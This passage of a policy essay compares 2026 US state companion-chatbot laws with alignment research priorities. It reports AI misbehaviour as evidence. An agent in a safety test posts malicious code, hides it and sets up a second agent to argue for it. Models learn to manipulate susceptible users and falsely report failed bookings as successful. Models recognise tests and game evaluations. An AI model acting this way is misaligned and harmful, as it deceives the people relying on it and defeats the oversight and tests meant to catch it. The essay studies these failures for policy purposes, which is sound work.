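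Legislators might have focused on children and on what chatbots say because of the deaths in the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) described policymakers of both parties considering new rules as lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and distress mounted. This explanation fits the crisis protocols very well, and it may also help explain why so many rules concern particular statements. The complaints quote chat logs, so legislators who followed the cases learned about the harm by reading specific messages.

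The deaths explain the focus on minors less well, because chatbots have been linked to harm in adults too. JCOTS lists a March 2026 lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide, and cites a *New York Times* count of more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots. If deaths alone had shaped the laws, the limits on manipulation would probably cover adults.

Elections may explain some of the difference. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 93 percent of voters, including 95 percent of Republicans, were concerned about what AI could expose children to. The organisation had an interest in the result because it was campaigning against a federal ban on state AI laws, but few politicians would expect to lose votes by protecting children.

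The deaths also don't explain disclosure requirements, which began before them. California passed its bot disclosure law in 2018, and the sponsor of Maine's law talked about customer service.

### The social media precedent

Several states had already passed "Kids Code" laws to make online services safer for young people. Pluribus News' *Chatbot risks prompt expansion of Kids Code bills* reported that the coalition behind them was extending its model bill to chatbots for 2026, and that at least half a dozen states expected legislation. A legislator who wanted to act quickly could borrow age checks, parental controls and limits on addictive design from these efforts. New York's 2026 law explicitly takes its approved age checks from the state's law on social media feeds.

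Commentators disagree about whether the borrowing is wise. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) objects that legislators are reusing an approach that failed for social media, where age verification and outright bans cut children off from the benefits without targeting the risks. JCOTS draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that companies' voluntary commitments did little, research alone couldn't deliver solutions in time, and a lack of public data delayed action. On this view, waiting for proof about chatbots would repeat the mistake.

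Social media therefore explains much of the focus on minors and engagement, and why legislators were willing to act on incomplete evidence. It explains little about rules on false credentials or suicide referrals, because a feed doesn't claim to be a therapist or answer a user who says they want to die.

### The child-safety exception

Federal pressure gave states another reason to write laws about children. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But it exempts "child safety protections", and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of this exemption.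 JCOTS doesn't name the states, but it was well placed to notice because it advises a legislature that was considering chatbot bills.

Events in Colorado fit this account. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by automated systems and had no special focus on children. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued to block it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. In the same session, the legislature also passed its chatbot law, which imposes extensive duties towards minors.

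The exemption can't have started the focus on children, though, because California's SB 243 and AB 1064 came first. States also kept passing laws that the exemption wouldn't protect. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found that, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, including its use by employers and the risk of catastrophe. The exemption probably encouraged legislators to focus their 2026 bills on children and made them more hesitant to extend the same protections to adults.

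Congress hadn't settled the matter by the end of November 2026. Several proposals would have overridden state laws to different degrees:

- In June, a House draft proposed a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
- The same month, the White House was offering to support federal online safety laws, including age verification, in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).
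- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state protections for minors and state rules for deployers, the companies that put AI systems into use. Both exemptions should protect most chatbot laws, but the state laws on catastrophic risk impose the kinds of developer obligations the bill would bar. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which may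 help her version.

### What free-speech law can explain

The First Amendment also gives legislators a reason to concentrate on children. The Supreme Court upheld age verification for pornography sites in 2025, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis of the blog Techdirt, who criticise both decisions, expect such restrictions to keep spreading. A legislator who expects a lawsuit has more reason to ban romantic role-play for 14-year-olds than for adults.

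But free-speech law makes the focus on outputs harder to explain. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that current doctrine protects AI-generated content as speech even when it does harm, and that courts will probably strike down rules on how platforms moderate content. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the government can't punish a chatbot's speech for being misleading or harmful, just as it can't punish other expression on those grounds. It objected to a New York bill that would have shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever a user seemed at risk of self-harm.

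Legislators who feared these arguments most would have regulated memory, notifications or testing and avoided lists of forbidden statements. Some did regulate those things, but most still wrote the lists. A better explanation is that rules on outputs are easy to enforce.

Nobody seems to have sued yet to block a companion chatbot law. This is weak evidence that companies accept the laws, because most of the laws don't take effect until 2027. The closest legal test of the notices they require is a case about social media. NetChoice sued on 13 November over a New York law that will require sites to display warnings scripted by the state (Foster 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). NetChoice argues that the mental health warnings compel companies to deliver the state's message, and points out that a court blocked a similar measure in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning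 Law*).

If NetChoice wins, the effect on chatbot notices may depend on their wording. A state can fairly easily defend "You are talking to an AI" because it is a plain fact. SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion about the product.

xAI made a broader argument in its suit against Colorado's AI Act, treating the development of an AI model as a form of expression, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If courts accepted that, even rules on training and design would face a First Amendment challenge, and legislators would gain less by regulating those instead of outputs.

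### What legislators say when asked

Surveys could show more directly what legislators believe, but the available ones are small and none covers companion chatbots. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Only 129 offices in 44 states responded, about 2 percent, and those who answered may have cared more about AI than their colleagues did.

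Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, while 27 percent agreed that those risks wouldn't be too hard to address. The parties disagreed more about the means, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans supporting formal government regulation.

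The researchers also studied four earlier state AI laws and found that both parties could usually support transparency and notice. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, they split over a proposal to make some employers report the race of applicants and hires. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial won unanimous support only after legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. They kept a requirement to give the public access to information about the software.

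This suggests another reason why all twelve companion laws require disclosure. Legislators can agree on it even when they disagree about the problem. A legislator who thinks dependence is the main danger may still vote for disclosure because a stronger measure wouldn't pass. The fact that all twelve laws require it is therefore poor evidence that legislators think the main risk is users mistaking a chatbot for a person.

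Opinion remains unsettled. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a more recent anonymous survey, which 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered in March 2026. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7 percent wanted states to do it. Among Republicans, 28 percent preferred federal regulation and 40 percent preferred state regulation, even though a president from their own party was trying to stop states from regulating AI. The percentages imply that about 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans responded, so a few different answers would change the results considerably.

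Reports by official state committees on AI provide richer evidence. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 they could find, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and compared the risks they mentioned with those in a database of research on AI risk. Overreliance and unsafe use came up in 27 percent of the committee reports and 32 percent of the research. Loss of human agency came up in 5 percent of the reports and 33 percent of the research. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones came up in none of the reports and 48 percent of the research. The researchers concluded that committees treated harm as something that happens to individuals and paid less attention to its effects on society.

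These committees weren't writing statutes, so they had little reason to worry about a First Amendment challenge. Nearly all had finished before Trump's order, and many before the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. If they already thought of AI risk mainly as harm to individuals, neither legal caution nor the publicised deaths can fully explain why the chatbot laws focus on such harm. Legislators and their advisers probably held much of that view before they wrote the bills.

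The people the committees consulted may have shaped some of this. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three represented civic groups. The committees also covered AI in general, from farming to policing, so their silence about a risk may mean only that nobody raised it.

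## How the bills compare with what alignment researchers put first

The state committee reports on AI never mentioned systems whose goals conflict with human ones, but alignment researchers rank that possibility among their top concerns. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher behind the practice of training chatbots on people's ratings, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

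Christiano's worry stems from the same training that produces flattering chatbots. That training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and more capable models are learning to game the grading. Legislators and alignment researchers mostly fear different results of the same training method.

### What researchers worry about most

Two international reports give a fair picture of researchers' priorities in 2026. One of them, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society (such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy). This edition covers only risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. It has no separate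 chapter on companion chatbots.

Casper and Mindermann led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its most urgent items are misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI that undermines human oversight.

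Reward hacking is one of four kinds of failure that come up repeatedly in alignment research. A model does this when it scores well on its measure of success without doing the intended task, as when one playing a boat-racing game circled a harbour for points instead of finishing the race. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common over the previous year for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

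A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, including by misleading them. Christiano's example comes from a safety test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. To complete its assigned challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued on its behalf. This is alarming but not a pure case of scheming, because the testers set the goal and the agent chose only the means. We also can't tell from one incident how often agents behave this way.

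Some models can tell when they are being tested, and according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some can also change their behaviour in response. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had suspected it was being tested. Casper and Mindermann distinguish a model that understates its dangerous abilities in a test from one that conceals its misalignment. Either behaviour would weaken any law that relies on testing.

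Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, depends partly on how long agents can work alone. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They judged that agents couldn't yet act on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement was soon out of date, and by September Governor Newsom was responding to agents that had hacked other companies.

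### Researchers who put present harm first

Researchers disagree about how much attention these failures deserve compared with harm that is already happening. In their paper on AI companions, Knox and colleagues call the topic critical but understudied, and urgent because of recent incidents, including suicides. Bengio and colleagues don't deny that present harms matter, but they leave many of them to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel.

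Casper and Mindermann write in their agenda that language models have been involved in suicides and have at times supported vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans. They call for ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, monitoring that identifies vulnerable users, and trials of a chatbot's effects on mental health, with a gradual release like that used in testing new drugs. No state has required such a trial.

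The two camps' explanations also overlap. Knox and colleagues list "misaligned optimization objectives" among the possible causes of harm from AI companions and give the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. An alignment researcher would recognise the problem, since engagement was a poor proxy for what was good for the user.

### How closely the fears match

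The table pairs each threat model in the chatbot laws with the nearest failure on the researchers' list.

| Threat model in the laws | Nearest failure in alignment research | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | A model that deceives people in pursuit of a goal | Partial |
| Missed crisis | A model that behaves worse in real use than in tests | Partial |
| Bad advice | None of the four (researchers treat it as unreliability) | Absent |
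| Engineered dependence | Reward hacking, where the reward is engagement | Partial |
| Sycophancy | Reward hacking, where the reward is user approval | Close |
| Human-likeness | None of the four | Absent |

Disclosure laws assume that a business is hiding its use of AI. In the GitHub incident, an AI agent hid that it was an AI without anyone at a company deciding that it should. A disclosure rule could in principle hold the company responsible, but a label wouldn't have helped because the agent itself was misleading people.

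Legislators' concern about chatbots missing a user's crisis also only partly matches what alignment researchers put first. Chatbots respond fairly well to explicit talk of suicide in a short exchange, which companies can easily test, but worse to hints scattered through a long one. This resembles the gap between tests and real use that researchers worry about, but nothing suggests that the chatbots recognised the tests. More likely, their training covered long conversations poorly.

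Engineered dependence is harder to classify. If a company builds a chatbot to keep children talking and it does, the chatbot is doing what its developer intended. It is misaligned with the child, and the fault lies with the people who chose the goal. The case is closer to what alignment researchers put first if the company only wanted satisfied users and training on their ratings accidentally produced a clingy chatbot. Washington's law covers some techniques that foster dependence, without distinguishing deliberate from accidental ones.

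The bills' concerns about bad advice and human-likeness have no close counterpart among alignment researchers' top priorities. When a chatbot invents a legal form, it has made a mistake that better training data might fix. Seeming human may be exactly what the developer and user both want from a chatbot.

The chatbot laws contain nothing about a model that works against its developer or that people can't shut down. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address those risks.

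### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

Sycophancy is the closest match because legislators and researchers both attribute it to training a model on people's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how far this could go. They took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users and was then adjusted to make well-rated replies more likely.

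When every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies, the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and it learned to encourage them. In another, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

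Most real people would object to a therapist who recommends drugs, so the researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. The model learned to encourage destructive behaviour in the susceptible users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

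Training a chatbot on user approval favours a version that tells users apart and gives each group the response it approves of, even if nobody at the company has thought of it. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of honest advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that adapts to each group gets all 100.

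Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original. The problem was more visible when the researchers had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but its reasoning often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive them. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so this isn't firm evidence that it intended to manipulate anyone.

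The experiment was limited because it involved no real people, used models that were small by 2026 standards, and tested settings where the researchers expected trouble. However, they found similar behaviour in a second family of models. They also think that ratings from paid staff are safer than ratings from users, because a model usually knows nothing about the staff member rating it and can't tailor its manipulation to that person.

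OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o made the worry more plausible a few months later, although nobody has shown that the update singled out susceptible people.

### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two outside researchers, is the largest study of real use so far. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma also led the 2023 paper on sycophancy that California's committee staff cited for both SB 243 and SB 53.

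The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Claude models classified the conversations and summarised patterns so that nobody had to read users' messages. Over 95 percent of the classifications checked were within one severity level of human ratings.

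Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

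Claude most often reinforced a false belief and seldom invented one. It emphatically agreed with something the user already suspected, such as that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. The user then built on the answer and came back with a bigger claim, much like the feedback loop that other researchers had proposed as a cause of delusions. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some users acted on theirs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

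The study also tested whether user approval is a safe guide for training. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where users had acted on the AI's advice or judgement in ways they often regretted. Training directly on these ratings would therefore reward some of the worst conversations.

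Anthropic doesn't seem to have done quite that. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and picked the answers rated highest by a model trained to predict which replies are helpful, honest and harmless. This didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, so Anthropic's scoring was better than raw approval but did little to discourage such answers.

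These figures estimate risk more than harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next. They cover one company's product, and that company ran most of the study. The problem appeared to grow in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude or its users had changed. The study also didn't test whether Claude targets susceptible people. Severe cases were more common among users who were vulnerable or emotionally attached, but that could happen even if Claude treated everyone alike, because these users may ask for more reassurance.

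Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to a much larger fear, argued for by other researchers, that people could gradually lose the ability to steer the economy and culture as AI takes over roles in both. If millions of people already let a chatbot decide what they believe and what to write to their partners, some of that influence will have passed to AI without any system escaping or scheming.

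### A worked example

Suppose a companion chatbot has a million users aged 13 to 17, who each have one conversation with it a week. All the numbers here are illustrative. Training on approval has taught the chatbot to recognise the 2 percent who are lonely and rely on it heavily. In half of its conversations with these 20,000 teenagers, it persuades them that their friends don't care about them and that only the chatbot understands. That makes 10,000 manipulative conversations a week, or 1 percent of the total.

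The chatbot complies with the most common rules. It says that it is an AI and shows a crisis line whenever someone mentions suicide, which these teenagers haven't done. It would remind them to take a break after three hours, but they log off after forty minutes.

A chatbot that manipulates users in 1 of every 100 conversations can pass a test of average behaviour. Suppose reviewers score conversations for safety from 0 to 100, giving 90 to a normal one and 30 to a manipulative one. This chatbot would average 89.4. A harmless chatbot that is slightly clumsy with everyone might average 88 and look worse.

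Counting failures works better than averaging, but it takes a large sample. If the company tests 100 conversations with typical users, it has a 37 percent chance of seeing no manipulation at all. It needs 299 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and it could easily mistake a single case for a fluke.

A test aimed at lonely teenagers needs far fewer conversations. Since half of these conversations go wrong, running five gives a 97 percent chance of catching at least one failure. The company would need about 96 to estimate the failure rate in this group to within ten percentage points. If it chose users at random, it would have to run around 4,800 conversations to include that many with lonely teenagers.

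These calculations assume that the simulated teenagers reveal their loneliness the way real ones do. If the test consists of isolated questions that reveal nothing about the user, the chatbot has no cue to react to, and even a million of them may not expose the fault. This is probably why the public tests missed it in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

Juneja and Lomidze offer a practical way to supply the cues. They tested Replika with simulated users, whose descriptions a clinical psychologist reviewed. The simulated users then answered standard questionnaires to check that they showed the intended symptoms. Each simulated user chatted with the app about family, work and hobbies before raising anything risky, because companion apps often treat a new account differently from one with a history.

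### Which laws could catch it

Several enacted laws have duties that could apply to this chatbot, but most depend on someone else finding the manipulation first.

| Duty | Would it catch the chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, crisis referral and timed reminders | No |
| Bans on promoting isolation (Washington, New York's 2026 law) | Only after someone finds the conversations |
| Risk assessment before release (Adam's Law) | Yes, if the operator tests susceptible teenagers |
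| Independent audit (Adam's Law) | Only if the operator's own tests found it |
| Incident reports (Adam's Law) | Yes, if a teenager or parent recognises the problem |

Washington's ban is also weak here because it covers promoting isolation only if the output is "designed" to do so, and nobody designed this behavior. New York's ban doesn't have that condition.

The risk assessment in Adam's Law is the most promising duty, but an operator could carry it out badly because the law's standard is severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", and the chatbot treats a typical child well. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 25 June version of the bill required operators to consider the known vulnerabilities of children and data from actual use. An operator that does both has a good chance of finding the problem. Colorado's draft rules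 would also help, because one of their test scenarios covers a chatbot that implies only it understands the child.

Data from actual use matters even more if the chatbot can recognise a test, because it might give impeccable replies to a simulated teenager but not to real ones. Checking real conversations raises a privacy problem, especially with children, but Sharma and colleagues' method shows that a company can look for patterns without staff reading individual chats.

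Incident reports start from the people who were harmed, so they don't depend on a sample happening to include a harmful conversation. If one manipulative conversation in a thousand led to a complaint, the operator in the example would get ten complaints a week, all describing much the same behaviour. But manipulated people often don't know they have been manipulated. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs still expressed belief in them, and such people are unlikely to complain, though parents might if they see the conversation.

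The limits on memory in New York's 2026 law and Adam's Law could make the manipulation harder. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model used background information about each user to find its targets. A chatbot without that information could still identify a lonely teenager, but only from the current conversation.

### The case that the laws treat symptoms

An alignment researcher could object that a list of forbidden outputs doesn't address the cause of the manipulation. If training still rewards approval, banning one tactic may lead to another. Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Instead of learning to lie about failed bookings, the booking chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to travel in such weather.

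Mixing in ordinary safety training worked poorly too, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the data. It barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, yet it improved the model's scores on public tests. An operator that trained its chatbot against the fourteen behaviours listed in Adam's Law could likewise end up with one that avoids all fourteen but keeps lonely children talking in some way the list doesn't cover. The law sensibly addresses part of this problem by requiring operators to justify relying only on public benchmarks.

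The objection also applies to control, because legislators who require a company to stop its chatbot from doing something assume that the company can. Developers can make a behaviour rarer, but the persistence of sycophancy suggests that they can't reliably remove it, and a small operator that rents its model can do even less. Hinton, who spoke alongside Christiano in Toronto, compared people supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. If he is right, reasonable measures and a written policy won't be enough for the systems that worry researchers most.

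Timing is also a problem, because large companies' first audits under Adam's Law may not come until 2029, when Christiano's three years will be nearly over.

However, some of the laws assume companies have less control over their AI than this criticism implies. Utah's liability clause makes a business liable for what its AI says, whatever the cause. A company that faces damages for harm it can't prevent can still, for example, train the AI on something other than approval, restrict who can use the product, or not release it. Adam's Law creates some of the same pressure by penalizing unintentional violations.

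### The case that they build capacity

Supporters of the laws can argue that states need practice before worse failures happen. Casper and Mindermann identify several needs that recur in every area of AI risk, from biological weapons to mental health, including shared incident reporting, agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, and secure ways for outsiders to test models. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Chatbot laws can supply some of that incentive now, and they concern victims whom voters and juries understand.

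A case in the California committee's analysis shows why procedures matter even when the technology works. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's posts about gun violence eight months earlier, and the company had banned the account but hadn't alerted the Canadian police. After the attack, the company discovered that the killer had opened another account. Court filings allege that ChatGPT had encouraged the violence and helped plan it. A developer whose monitoring flags a dangerous AI agent will face the same kind of decision about whom to tell and how quickly.

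It is uncertain how much of this capacity would carry over. An official who has learned to judge whether a company's tests reflect how teenagers really use its chatbot would be better prepared to judge tests for dangerous abilities, because both kinds of test fail when they don't resemble real use. But officials can learn that a chatbot manipulated a teenager from a chat log or perhaps a worried parent. They might have neither source when a model deceives its developer, and consumer hotlines won't receive reports of it. The audits are the weakest part of the argument, because an auditor who only checks that a company followed its own policies gains little experience examining models. Letting outsiders see the results would build more expertise. The June version of Adam's Law directed the attorney general to give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

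Researchers can also learn from the legislators. Williams and colleagues had to simulate their vulnerable users, partly because training a chatbot to exploit real ones would be unethical. Millions of real people have since used companion apps, and the resulting complaints and chat logs are evidence of what happens when a system learns to please someone who can't judge it well. Researchers who expect future systems to fool expert supervisors in much the same way have good reason to study those cases, although a lonely teenager is a very different supervisor from an engineer.
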